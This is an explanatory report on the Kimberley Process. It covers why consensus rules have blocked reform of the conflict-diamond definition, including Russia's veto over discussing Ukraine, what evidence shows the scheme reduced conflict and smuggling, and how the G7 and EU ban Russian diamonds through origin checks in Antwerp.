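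Zimbabwe's own institutions reached similar conclusions. In 2013 a parliamentary inquiry suggested that the state mining company might have been forced to accept Mbada and Canadile as partners. In 2016 President Robert Mugabe's government accused the seven companies at Marange of widespread looting, shut them down and merged their operations into a state-owned company. Anjin, accused of smuggling $200 million worth of diamonds to China, returned to Marange in 2019 at the government's invitation.

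## Why can the participants not agree to change the rules?

Participants in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus, so a single government can block any change to the rules. Many participants want to widen the original definition of conflict diamonds, but they disagree about how wide it should be, and at least one participant has objected to each proposal. Since 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep its war in Ukraine off the agenda.

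### One objection is enough

Under the core document, which the Council of the European Union annexed to its regulation, the chair should "conduct consultations" if participants cannot reach consensus. The document gives no further step and does not define consensus. Under the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), consensus means that no participant present formally objects, so a silent or absent government cannot block a proposal.

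A government can also object to a decision about itself, though the Republic of Congo had no chance to do so in 2004 because the chair removed it from the KP by issuing a notice between plenaries. *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010) describes how governments changed the resolution that the KP chair drafts each year for the UN General Assembly. In 2009 Venezuela insisted on removing every reference to Venezuela, Zimbabwe every reference to Zimbabwe, and China every reference to human rights. The General Assembly then passed a text that mentioned none of the issues that had occupied the KP most over the previous two years.

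The veto covers procedure too. Any participant can propose an agenda item, but the plenary has to adopt the agenda, and one objection keeps the item off. Even if a third of the participants back a government's request for a special session, a single opponent can defeat it. Changing the decision rule would itself take consensus, so any government that benefits from its veto can block the change.

The KP's founders considered voting. According to Smillie, a working paper from August 2001 contained two options. One kept consensus for substance but allowed a simple majority to settle procedure. The other allowed majority votes on everything once consensus had failed, but required a larger majority for a list of special matters. The negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure, so they settled for the sentence about consultations.

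### IMPACT leaves, and a reform cycle fails

The core document provides for periodic reviews of the scheme, and campaigners hoped that participants would adopt major reforms at their December 2017 plenary in Brisbane. IMPACT, which as Partnership Africa Canada had helped to create the KP, announced on the last day of the plenary that it was leaving the scheme.

Besides objecting to the definition, IMPACT (2017) told the plenary that government controls did not provide the traceability evidence needed to show that a diamond was clean, so the certificate gave shoppers false confidence. "Consumers are being sold something that is not real," its director, Joanne Lebert, told the meeting, according to IMPACT's *Non-profit announces departure from conflict diamonds certification scheme*. The group also objected to a growing tolerance for personal attacks on campaigners. Global Witness had left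 in 2011, so the two groups that had campaigned hardest for a certificate in 2000 were now both outside the scheme.

The three-year review cycle still had almost two years left. Rapaport reported that the World Diamond Council (WDC) wanted to extend the definition of conflict diamonds to cover human rights abuses, labour rights and all forms of systemic violence. Its president at the time, Stephane Fischler, thought agreement was very close.

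The cycle ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a new definition. Shamiso Mtisi, who coordinated the Civil Society Coalition, called the plenary "a sad and surreal spectacle" in IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) and complained that governments had become absorbed in procedural talks. In its *Press release on behalf of the Civil Society Coalition*, the KP Civil Society Coalition described the KP as a government-dominated body that could not rise above national interests. The industry also regretted the result, calling it a missed opportunity in Engineering News' *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope*. Campaigners and diamond companies had both wanted a wider definition, but they were observers and could not vote.

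### How Russia kept Ukraine off the agenda

Russia mines more diamonds than any other country, and its government owns a third of Alrosa, the leading Russian producer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked the KP to discuss whether Russian diamonds were funding the war at a meeting in Botswana that June. Russia objected, with support from Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022). Jacob Thamage of Botswana, the KP's chair that year, told Reuters that after a long debate delegates had adopted an agenda that left out the war, SABC News reported.

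Russia's delegate wrote in May that events in Ukraine were "absolutely beyond the scope" of the Kimberley Process, according to the Inquirer's *Top producer Russia thwarts move to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’*. Rapaport's *Russia Is ‘Elephant in the Room’ as KP Session Ends* reports that the Russian finance ministry later accused the Civil Society Coalition and a small minority of Western governments of politicising the scheme and distorting its principles.

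The wording of the definition supports Russia, since a national army is not a rebel movement. Edward Asscher, then president of the WDC, also said a war between two sovereign states "clearly falls outside" the mandate, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda*.

That argument is a good one against banning Russian stones under the present definition, but a poor reason to refuse a discussion. Under the core document, plenaries exist to discuss how effective the scheme is, and some of the governments asking for the debate wanted to change the definition Russia was relying on. Cheryl Urban of Canada's foreign ministry argued in an October 2022 letter that the KP could not remain a credible guarantor of conflict-free diamonds if it refused even to consider the question. The letter appears in Rubel & Ménasché's *Kimberley Process rejects efforts to put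 Russia on Agenda*.

At the plenary in Gaborone that November, delegates could not even agree on how to record that some governments had asked for a debate. JCK reported that the dispute held up the communiqué, the joint statement that normally closes a plenary. Participants eventually adopted one with the letters attached, according to the European Commission's *The Plenary of the Kimberly Process adopts a final Communiqué in Botswana* (2022).

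Russia blocked the subject again in 2024. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accused Russia of having "abused the rules around consensus". But the 2003 rules do not limit the grounds for an objection, so Russia was using a power that every participant has.

### The African proposal

A second three-year review followed the invasion. Angola chaired the review committee, with South Africa as vice-chair, and the definition was first on its list, according to the World Diamond Council's *A work in progress*. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents diamond-producing governments, proposed a new definition. It would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It would also have mentioned diamond-mining communities as people the KP should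 protect, and added "systematic or widespread violence" to the conduct the scheme covers.

Participants debated the text in Dubai from 17 to 21 November 2025. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by government forces. The table shows how much the two sides disagreed.

| Source of the violence | Existing definition | African text | Western position |
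|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels fighting a government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A gang or mercenary company with no tie to rebels | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Soldiers who attack diggers, as at Marange in Zimbabwe | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| An army that invades another country | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

African governments objected to the last two rows on grounds of sovereignty. They argued that judging state forces would take the KP beyond its purpose, politicise its work and divide its members, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). They also accused Western governments of bypassing the KP with their sanctions on Russian diamonds. Ellah Muchemwa, the association's executive director, pointed out that there are far fewer rebel movements than when the KP began, so the old definition now covers little. She also worried about consumer confidence,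 because producing countries were already losing revenue in a weak diamond market.

In the EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU argued that diamond money must never pay for conflict of any kind, and that stones linked to widespread violence by state forces are conflict diamonds too. Many people at the meeting suspected that the EU was mainly thinking of Russia, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS and a member of the Civil Society Coalition, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He thought the proposal never had a chance. The suspicion may be right, but it doesn't answer the EU's argument. Campaigners had asked for the definition to cover state forces because of Marange, long before the invasion of Ukraine.

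The WDC supported the African text. Its president, Feriel Zerouki, said that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the KP should use the UN's phrase, "non-state armed groups". Her objection was partly about wording, and drafters could have found another term, since treaties such as the Geneva Conventions restrain governments' own armies. It was harder to agree on whether to cover those armies at all, and the UN phrase leaves them out.

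The Civil Society Coalition sided with the Western governments on the text. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, thought that omitting state forces lowered standards, and he did not want to choose between permitted and forbidden kinds of violence. He also used the argument about sovereignty against its proponents, since one participant had invaded another, Ukraine.

### Who blocked agreement?

Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who chaired the meeting for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), blamed a "very small minority". He said 30 countries, including every African delegation present, had endorsed the new text. The WDC also blamed a few participants and said a wide majority was in favour. Bamenjo disagreed, telling the plenary that "vetoes came from all sides", according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025).

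Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different proposals. Six participants stopped the African text. If Western governments had proposed a text that covered state forces, African governments and Russia would have stopped it. The size of the minority also depends on whether the EU counts as one participant. IDEX Online counted each member state separately and arrived at 32 dissenting countries. The 30 supporters are about half of the KP's participants, so they form a wide majority only if silent delegations count as supporters.

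The Western governments could have accepted the African text as a first step. It would have covered some violence that the present definition ignores, without removing any existing protection. But they had a reason to hold out, because a new definition might stand for another twenty years, and the African producers would have had little reason to reopen it once they had the version they wanted. Under a consensus rule, governments can't count on improving a compromise later, which makes them less willing to accept one.

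### No chair for 2026

The Dubai plenary also failed to choose the next chair. Israel had already blocked a bid from Qatar, and Zimbabwe volunteered but withdrew at the last minute. The UAE, which had held the chair for two years, offered to stay for a third. South Africa objected that the post should rotate, and the 2003 rules do limit a chair to two consecutive years. South Africa suggested that the secretariat run the scheme instead, but some delegates thought that might break the rules too.

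Some governments cannot or will not chair the Kimberley Process because the chair has to pay for and host two international meetings. JCK reported that politics had further reduced the number of possible chairs, because Russia and the EU would now veto each other immediately, although both had held the chair without trouble in the past decade. The United States did not attend, even online.

Participants ended the plenary without a communiqué and gave themselves two more weeks to find a chair. They eventually chose India, which became vice-chair on 25 December and chair a week later, according to a market bulletin from BFSL (2025).

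### Would voting have worked better?

Defenders of consensus argue that the big diamond producers would never have joined a scheme in which other governments could outvote them. Smillie, who wants voting, partly agrees, because the KP needed every major producing, trading and cutting country from the start, so each had to be comfortable with the agreement. Russia, for example, classified its production figures and said it would not join a system that revealed them.

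Yet Russia was sharing production data with other participants by 2004. Its early refusal shows that large producers could bargain hard, but not that they would have stayed out permanently. The defence is also weaker now than in 2002, when there was no club to be shut out of. A producer that left today would lose its lawful buyers, unless enough of those buyers left too.

Smillie proposed that a simple majority should decide when consensus fails, with a 75 per cent majority required to suspend a participant or change the list of members. If the governments that took sides in Dubai had voted, the African text would have won by 30 to 6, or 83 per cent, over the objections of the governments and campaigners who most wanted reform. The vote would have ended the deadlock, but the text would not have covered soldiers like those at Marange. The outcome of a 2022 vote on whether to discuss Ukraine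 is harder to guess, because six participants asked for the debate, five opposed it and most of the others took no public position.

Winning a vote would not have made the losing side comply. The KP's rules take effect only through national law, so the EU or Russia might have ignored a decision if outvoted. Consensus at least produces rules that every government has said it can accept.

Requiring consensus still has serious drawbacks. Smillie pointed out that the KP deals with smuggling and war, where delay does damage, and that a veto favours whoever prefers the status quo. The definition of conflict diamonds has stayed the same since 2003, even though almost nobody in Dubai defended it as adequate. Two founding campaign groups have left the scheme, and Western governments have acted outside it against Russian diamonds.

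The first option in the 2001 working paper, majority votes on procedure, looks better than either extreme. It would have let participants choose a chair and decide whether to discuss Ukraine, without imposing any new duty on a government that disagreed. Governments would argue about what counts as procedure, and Russia would surely say that an agenda item about its war is not procedural. But the main obstacle is that participants would need consensus to adopt the change.

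### New Delhi, 2026

Participants met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with 51 of the 60 attending in person or online. Ronnie VanderLinden, the WDC's new president, asked them to settle the definition that week rather than wait for another review cycle, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The next cycle is due to start in 2028.

Webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026) lists four administrative decisions by the participants. Two set the secretariat's funding mechanism for 2027 to 2029 and its budget for 2027. Another chose Armenia as the next vice-chair. The fourth provides for continuity of leadership when there is no vice-chair, which should help the KP avoid a repeat of the gap in 2025. All four keep the organisation running, and none changes which diamonds it certifies.

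The definition did not change, and VanderLinden did not say which participants had prevented agreement. Delegates also did not settle a smaller dispute over what to call natural and synthetic diamonds. IDEX Online reported that the plenary had again ended without a communiqué, although VanderLinden had asked for one at the opening. Yashvir Singh, who chaired the KP for India, recorded the outcomes in his own statement.

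According to the Civil Society Coalition, participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were helping to finance Russia's war. VanderLinden said the WDC would ask Ghana to take up the definition when it became chair in 2027.

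## Did the scheme reduce the trade in conflict diamonds?

Conflict diamonds make up a far smaller share of the world's rough diamonds than in the late 1990s, but much of the fall came before the Kimberley Process (KP) began in January 2003. Supporters of the KP often say the share dropped from as much as 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The first figure is the top of a wide range of estimates, and the second leaves out diamonds that fund government violence.

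The claim also combines four outcomes that can change separately: how much rebels earn from diamonds, how much fighting there is, how many diamonds smugglers get past customs, and how badly armed men treat miners. For example, a war can end while smuggling continues, and soldiers can take diamond fields from rebels but treat the miners no better.

### Where the two percentages come from

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the plans for the scheme in June 2002. GAO's *International Trade* (2002) gave estimates that conflict diamonds made up about 3 to 15 per cent of the rough diamond trade by value. Many of the estimates were based on the past production capacity of rebel-held fields. Some industry experts disputed the higher figure because they thought it included ordinary smuggling.

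The low estimates came from the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict*, De Beers put conflict diamonds at 3.7 per cent of world production in 1999, which newspapers often rounded up to 4 per cent. Matthew Runci also gave 4 per cent when he testified to Congress for the World Diamond Council (*Statement of Matthew A. Runci, Ph.D*, 2000), but he counted only stones that rebels had seized and sold to buy weapons.

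Campaign groups cited figures of up to 15 per cent. At a hearing in May 2000, Tony Hall, a congressman with a bill on conflict diamonds, said "somewhere between 5 and 15 percent" but gave no source (House Committee on International Relations, *Africa's Diamonds*, 2000). Sierra Leone's ambassador in Washington, John Leigh, chose 10 to 15 per cent but did give a reason, which JCK reported was the large number of stones coming out of Liberia.

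Trade data only partly support Leigh. Importing countries recorded $290 million worth of rough diamonds from Liberia in 1999, or about 4 per cent of the value of world production. Adding all of these to De Beers' estimate would give about 8 per cent. Even that is too high, because dealers had sent some of the stones from Russia and elsewhere through Liberia to avoid Belgian import taxes.

The highest estimate came from Global Witness, which claimed that 20 per cent of diamond jewellery on sale had passed through combatants' hands. De Beers replied with an estimate of 1.5 per cent, counting only diamonds from UNITA, the Angolan rebel group. It left out Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo because they had ceasefires, according to JCK's *The Fight Over 'Dirty Diamonds'*.

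Some of these percentages are shares of production and others are shares of trade, which makes them harder to compare. Rough diamonds cross several borders, so world exports in 2000 were worth about three times as much as world production. The same $250 million of rebel sales would be about 3 per cent of production but about 1 per cent of trade.

The figure of less than 1 per cent has even less published support. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance* repeated it in November 2025 but qualified it with "allegedly". De Beers had already put the share below 2 per cent in April 2002, almost nine months before the scheme began.

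Still, a share below 1 per cent is plausible under the KP's definition. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) calculates from KP statistics that participants produced an average of $11.9 billion worth of rough diamonds a year between 2004 and 2013. The fields that rebels held in Côte d'Ivoire yielded at most $23 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of that. Even the Central African Republic's entire reported output averaged 0.4 per cent.

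The share would be much higher if the definition also covered soldiers who attack diggers and armies that invade other countries. Zimbabwe's diamonds averaged 1.8 per cent of world production by value over the same decade, and its exports in 2012, after Marange stones had entered legal trade, were worth more than three times its average output. Russia mined 22 per cent. Under this wider definition, the share today would be at least 1 per cent.

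The narrow definition lowered the early estimates too. In October 1999 the armies of Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were fighting as allies in a war in the Congo, set up a joint company, Cosleg, to mine and buy diamonds there. Its diamonds helped pay for the war, but they did not count as conflict diamonds because they funded the government's side.

### The wars ended first

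In 2002 Angolan soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, and his movement signed a ceasefire. The same year, officials in Sierra Leone declared that the rebels there had finished disarming, and most of the warring parties in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reached a political agreement. De Beers' estimate for 1999 covered these three countries. Two of the three wars were over by January 2003, when the KP began, so rebel diamond sales would have fallen sharply between 1999 and 2004 even without it.

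UNITA's military losses in 1999, UN sanctions and De Beers' refusal to buy suspect stones had already made diamonds less useful to rebels. A De Beers representative said in 2000 that the industry's efforts had cut the price of conflict diamonds by about 30 per cent. *Development Diamonds and Poverty Diamonds* credited UN peacekeepers with putting "a serious damper" on rebels' opportunities. The UN's three largest forces at the time were in Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

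The KP might still have helped to keep the peace. Rebels have less reason to seize a diamond field if no lawful buyer will take its stones, so the scheme may have deterred some rebellions. Some of its effects could also have come before it took effect, because Sierra Leone started using certificates in 2000 and dealers knew that stricter rules were coming. To test these ideas, researchers need to compare places where diamonds could and could not finance a rebellion.

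### Battles near diamond rivers

Binzel and colleagues made such a comparison for all of Africa. They divided the continent into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and recorded whether each square had any battles in each year from 1997 to 2013. A battle meant violence between two politically organised armed groups.

They then identified the squares where people might find alluvial diamonds, using a map from *Diamonds, Rebel's and Farmer's Best Friend* (Rigterink 2020). Rigterink had located rock likely to contain diamonds and followed nearby rivers downstream for up to 600 kilometres. The map marked 689 squares, just under 7 per cent of the total. They chose it over records of actual mining because war affects where people dig and the records are poor.

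| Period | Diamond squares with a battle in a given year | Other squares with a battle in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| 2002 to 2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 2006 to 2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 2010 to 2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in ordinary squares from the change in diamond squares. Between the first two periods, the share with a battle fell by 4.8 percentage points in diamond squares and by 0.5 points elsewhere, a difference of 4.3 points. The full model also adjusts for each square's usual level of violence and for events that affected all of Africa in a given year, and it measures every change from 2001. With this model, Binzel and colleagues estimated that the KP reduced the chance of a battle by 5.5 points in 2002 to 2005, and by 6.5 and 7.2 points in the two later periods. They concluded that the scheme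 had more than halved the frequency of armed conflict in diamond areas.

Additional tests rule out some other explanations. A second database of armed conflicts gave a similar result of 5.1 points for 2002 to 2005. Squares suitable for alluvial gold, which people also dig by hand but which needs no KP certificate, showed no similar fall, so the decline was not part of a general improvement in small-scale mining areas. Rebels also seem unlikely to have moved to gold fields in large numbers during these years, since battles there would then have become more common.

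The end of the wars is harder to rule out as an explanation. The comparison assumes that, without the KP, battles would have followed the same trend in diamond squares as elsewhere. But rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone had fought to control diamond fields, so peace would have reduced battles most in those places even without the KP. Binzel and colleagues also compared diamond squares with other squares in the same country and year, and found a fall of 4.5 points for 2002 to 2005. That comparison controls for anything that affected a whole country equally, but a peace agreement has more effect where most of the fighting was.

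When they left out Angola and Sierra Leone, the estimate for 2002 to 2005 fell to 2.8 points. Even this figure depends heavily on using 2001 as the starting point, because diamond squares in the rest of Africa were relatively violent that year. If the average for 1997 to 2000 is used instead, the estimates imply a fall of only about 1 point in 2002 to 2005 and 2 to 3 points later. Binzel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 2001 and the earlier four years as a whole, so the true effect could be nearer to their 2.8 points. But the evidence for a large effect outside Angola and Sierra Leone is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

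The timing raises another doubt. The study treats 2002 as the first year of the KP because governments that could issue certificates agreed in March 2002 to start immediately. The estimated effect was already 4.2 points that year. Participants did not have to refuse uncertified stones until 2003, and many governments were still unprepared then. A fall this early fits the peace agreements better than the trade ban.

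The KP's effect could also be tested by comparing alluvial areas with deep mines instead of with the whole of Africa. Both produce diamonds for the same world market, but rebels can exploit river gravel far more easily, so battles should fall more around alluvial diamonds if the KP deprived rebels of money. This comparison would also rest on a doubtful assumption, that nothing else changed differently in the two kinds of area. The African countries with mostly deep mining were Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Tanzania, which had no diamond-funded rebellions to end. Binzel and colleagues used deep deposits only for a check. They left out the 178 squares likely to contain them, in case new rules for large mining companies had affected the result, and still found falls of 4.4 to 6 points.

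Earlier research was less conclusive. Binzel and colleagues cite two studies. A 2016 paper by Heffernan compared countries that have alluvial diamonds with an artificial control group built from other countries and found less conflict after the KP began. A 2017 study by Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect, but it concentrated on industrial mines, where the KP matters least.

### When diamond prices rise

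Rigterink studied changes in the world price of diamonds rather than the KP itself. When the price rose, violence became less intense in diamond-rich countries as a whole but more intense in their diamond-producing regions. She argues that higher prices raise earnings, which gives people a reason to keep working instead of joining a rebellion, but also make the diamond fields more valuable to loot.

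Her data cover 2004 to 2015, so the link between diamond prices and local violence persisted while the KP was in force. The fields evidently still had value to armed men despite the certificates. But she has no data from before 2003, so her results cannot show whether the link had weakened.

Rigterink's findings also suggest that the study of battles may exaggerate the KP's benefit. A trade ban lowers the price that miners get for uncertified stones, which could reduce fighting around the diamond fields but, by making people poorer, increase it elsewhere in the same country. Part of the difference between the two kinds of area would then come from extra violence outside the diamond fields.

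### Legal exports and government revenue

Sierra Leone is the usual example of the KP's success in bringing diamonds into legal trade. It officially exported only 36,384 carats in the three years from 1997 to 1999, compared with about 2 million carats a year in the 1960s. Between 2004 and 2013 it reported producing an average of 528,000 carats a year.

The trade grew much less than the official figures suggest. GAO estimated African exports from the records of importing countries, which include stones that never passed through an official export office. The table compares these estimates with the production that governments later reported to the KP. Because exports and production are different measures, and prices changed in between, only large differences are informative.

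| Country | Estimated exports in 1996, $ million | Estimated exports in 2000, $ million | Average yearly production, 2004 to 2013, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 254 | 633 | 1,071 |
| Sierra Leone | 114 | 14 | 129 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 856 | 729 | 328 |
| Guinea | 85 | 163 | 39 |
| Central African Republic | 113 | 169 | 51 |
| Ghana | 226 | 59 | 18 |

In 1997, in the middle of the war, importers recorded $129 million worth of diamonds from Sierra Leone, the same as the country's average output under the KP. Much of the growth in legal exports therefore probably came from dealers switching to the official channel. That was still a gain, because a government can tax and regulate only the diamonds it knows about.

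Angola's recorded exports more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, before the Kimberley Process existed. The army was recapturing diamond fields, and in 2000 the government gave a single company the sole right to buy the country's diamonds. Output rose further after the war, but nobody can tell from these totals how much of the rise the certificates caused.

The other four countries reported less to the KP than importers had attributed to them in 2000. Dealers may have been passing off stones from elsewhere as coming from these countries, and the KP may have made this harder. But governments would also report less if exporters declared false prices or smugglers took more stones out. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, illicit diamonds may make up as much as 70 per cent of production, according to Verité's *Trafficking Risk in Sub-Saharan African Supply Chains*.

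The benefit to government budgets varied widely. Sierra Leone charged a 3 per cent export tax in 2000, which would have brought in about $423,000. At the same rate, its average output under the KP would yield about $3.9 million a year, nine times as much but still a small sum for a country rebuilding after a war. Raising the tax would have given dealers more reason to smuggle. Botswana's government earned about $1.2 billion from diamonds in 2000, without the KP, because it jointly owned large deep mines that it could easily supervise.

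### Smuggling changed direction

False labelling had fallen sharply before the KP began. In 1996 importers recorded $793 million of rough diamonds as coming from African countries that mined none, mainly the Republic of Congo and the Gambia. By 2000 the figure was $64 million. The fall didn't last everywhere. The Republic of Congo was exporting millions of carats again by 2004, when participants removed it from the scheme.

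Smugglers also responded quickly to differences between neighbouring countries' rules. Before the UN banned Liberian diamonds in 2001, Sierra Leone's diamonds were smuggled out through Liberia. After the ban, UN investigators found Liberian diamonds leaving through Sierra Leone, which by then had a certificate system. Some of the growth in Sierra Leone's legal exports may therefore have come from Liberian diamonds. A Sierra Leonean official also told GAO that some rebel diamonds might be passing through the legal system.

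Smugglers still moved conflict diamonds through neighbouring countries after 2003. Petrova described diamonds from the rebel-held north of Côte d'Ivoire reaching world markets through Guinea and Mali. Stones smuggled from the Central African Republic later passed through its neighbours too.

The evidence that the KP reduced smuggling overall is weak. The KP probably persuaded some dealers in Sierra Leone to export legally, but there is no reliable count of smuggled stones across Africa before or after 2003.

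### Rebel income

Rebels earn much less from diamonds than they did in the 1990s. De Beers' low estimate for 1999 was $255 million across three countries, and the rebel-held fields in Côte d'Ivoire later produced less than a tenth of that. But most of the fall came because two rebel groups were defeated or disarmed, not because rebels who still held diamond fields could no longer sell the stones.

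Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic are better tests of the KP, because rebels there held diamond fields while the scheme was running. In both countries, people kept selling stones through smugglers. The bans probably lowered the price, as the industry's boycott had done before 2003. A lower price reduces rebel income, but armed groups can pass on part of the loss by paying diggers less.

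A government can also cut off rebels without stopping smuggling. In research on Sierra Leone cited by Binzel and colleagues, Engwicht argued that strict enforcement may matter less than keeping rebel-financing stones out of the formal market, by whatever means. A peacetime smuggler who avoids a 3 per cent tax costs the government money but does not fund a rebellion. By this standard, Sierra Leone's system could succeed even if many dealers continued to evade it.

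### What battle counts leave out

None of the studies of conflict measured how armed men or employers treated miners. The battle count used by Binzel and colleagues excludes attacks on civilians, which the same database records separately, so a massacre of diggers and villagers like the one at Marange could take place in a diamond square without raising the count.

The end of the war in Sierra Leone freed diggers from rebels who had forced them to work. But IPIS argues that the scheme does more to conceal problems in the diamond trade than to solve them. The certification of Marange's diamonds supports that view most clearly.

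## Why did the G7 set up its own ban on Russian diamonds?

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, belongs to the Kimberley Process (KP) and issues valid KP certificates for its exports. Those certificates remained valid after Russia invaded Ukraine, because the KP counts stones as conflict diamonds only if they are linked to rebels. After Russia vetoed KP discussion of the war, the Group of Seven (G7) and the EU closed their markets to Russian diamonds. The G7 members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Italy.

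### Lawful stones from a country at war

Russia mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, or 32 per cent of the world total, according to Sputnik's *俄阿尔罗萨公司：2026年全球钻石开采量将降至40年来最低* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, calculated the world total from Kimberley Process reports. Russia's output had fallen by 15.6 per cent in a year, but Russia was still the largest producer.

The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) estimated that diamonds earned Russia €4 billion a year, including about €1.5 billion from exports to the EU. A European ban alone would have left Russia most of this income. The Commission argued that a ban could work only if it covered a major part of the world's retail market. The United States, the largest market for diamond jewellery, was therefore essential.

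The United States had already banned diamonds of Russian origin in March 2022, but the ban had a large gap. A Russian diamond polished in India could enter the United States as an Indian one, because under customs law a product can acquire a new country of origin if it is substantially changed there. KP certificates could not close this gap, because KP control ends once a stone is polished.

G7 leaders agreed on a joint ban on 6 December 2023. The EU adopted its regulation on 18 December, and President Biden signed an executive order on 22 December.

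### Closing the route through third countries

The governments first banned diamonds that came directly from Russia, then Russian diamonds cut in other countries. The American dates come from *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determinations* (2024), by the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The British dates come from the UK government's *Guidance on third country processed Russian diamonds measures*.

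| Rule | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on diamonds of Russian origin | 1 January 2024 | March 2022 | 1 January 2024 |
| Ban on Russian stones of 1 carat or more cut elsewhere | 1 March 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| Ban on Russian stones of 0.5 carats or more cut elsewhere | 1 September 2024 | 1 September 2024 | 1 September 2024 |
| Stones outside Russia before the cut-off dates | Exempt, with documents | Licensed until 1 September 2027 | Covered by a general licence |

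In the EU, the thresholds apply to a diamond's weight when it arrives, whether it is rough or polished. Cutting often removes more than half of a stone's weight. If an Indian workshop cuts a 0.9-carat Russian stone down to 0.4 carats, a European jeweller may lawfully import the polished stone. The threshold means officials and traders don't have to trace very small stones, but it also leaves Russia a lawful way to sell them.

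Jewellery is a larger gap. The EU bans jewellery from Russia, and it planned to extend the ban on 1 September 2024 to jewellery made elsewhere with Russian diamonds of 0.5 carats or more. In June 2024 the Council of the European Union postponed the extension without setting a new date, and its April 2026 amendment did not set one either. An importer therefore cannot lawfully bring in a loose one-carat Russian diamond polished in India, but can bring in the same diamond if it is set in a ring there. The 2024 US rules likewise ban jewellery of Russian origin and jewellery exported from Russia.

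The EU's ban on Russian diamonds cut in other countries has covered synthetic diamonds since September 2024. Britain added them to its own ban in 2025, according to the UK government's *Guidance on third country processed Russian synthetic diamonds measures*.

### Stones that left Russia before the ban

When the bans began, dealers and cutters around the world held Russian stones they had bought lawfully, along with many stones of unrecorded origin. A retroactive ban would have punished these dealers and cutters without taking any money from Russia, which had already been paid.

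The EU exempts stones that were already in the EU or any other country except Russia before the relevant ban took effect. Owners must prove where the stones were on that date. Belgian companies can register their stock with the authorities, who inspect the stones before export and issue a "grandfather" certificate that makes re-importing them easier. The UK government's *General Trade Licence for sanctioned Russian diamonds processed in third countries* allows imports of stones that have stayed outside Russia since the cut-off dates.

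The American exemption is a temporary licence that OFAC has extended twice. The first version ran until September 2025. The third, *General License No. 104B* (2026), replaced the second on 26 August 2026 and runs until 1 September 2027. To qualify, stones must have been outside Russia before 1 March 2024 if they weigh a carat or more, or before 1 September 2024 if they weigh at least half a carat.

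IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reported that Indian polishers and American importers held many of these stones, and described the exemption as covering both rough and polished diamonds. But a note in the licence keeps the ban on diamonds of Russian origin. An uncut Russian stone is still of Russian origin, so the exemption helps only stones that were cut in another country.

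An exemption becomes more useful to smugglers the longer it lasts, because a dealer can claim that a newly mined stone is old stock. IDEX Online put the stones eligible for exemption at well below 5 per cent of a year's world supply. If that is right, large quantities of "old" Russian diamonds arriving in 2027 should make customs officers suspicious.

### What Antwerp checks

To enforce the G7 ban, officials need to know where each larger stone was mined, which a mixed-origin certificate may not show. The EU at first accepted KP certificates as evidence of origin if the parcel contained no Russian stones. Since 1 March 2025, it has required the certificates to list every country where the stones were mined, except for stones that already have a G7 or grandfather certificate.

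All natural rough diamonds of 0.5 carats or more must also go through the Diamond Office in Antwerp, where Belgium's economics ministry verifies them. If a parcel arrives in another member state, the importer must pay to move it there. Belgium already handled 99.99 per cent of the EU's rough imports, so the rule changed few delivery routes within the EU.

The importer must have the following information ready, in addition to the KP certificate:

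- the names of the buyer and seller
- the customs codes and a description of the goods
- the number of parcels, their weight and their value
- the places of export and import, and the route where relevant
- an invoice or consignment note

Officials examine the stones, record them in a registry and issue a G7 certificate, a 35-digit number that goes on the import declaration. A certified stone can leave the EU and return without a second origin check, though the ordinary KP and customs checks still apply. Other G7 members accept the certificate as evidence that a diamond is not Russian.

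Inspectors can spot a parcel that does not match its papers, for example because a stone is too heavy, but they cannot prove where a diamond was mined because scientists have not agreed on a method. If a dealer in another country has mixed Russian stones into a parcel and obtained a KP certificate that omits Russia, the Antwerp office may have no way to tell.

### Twice postponed, then replaced

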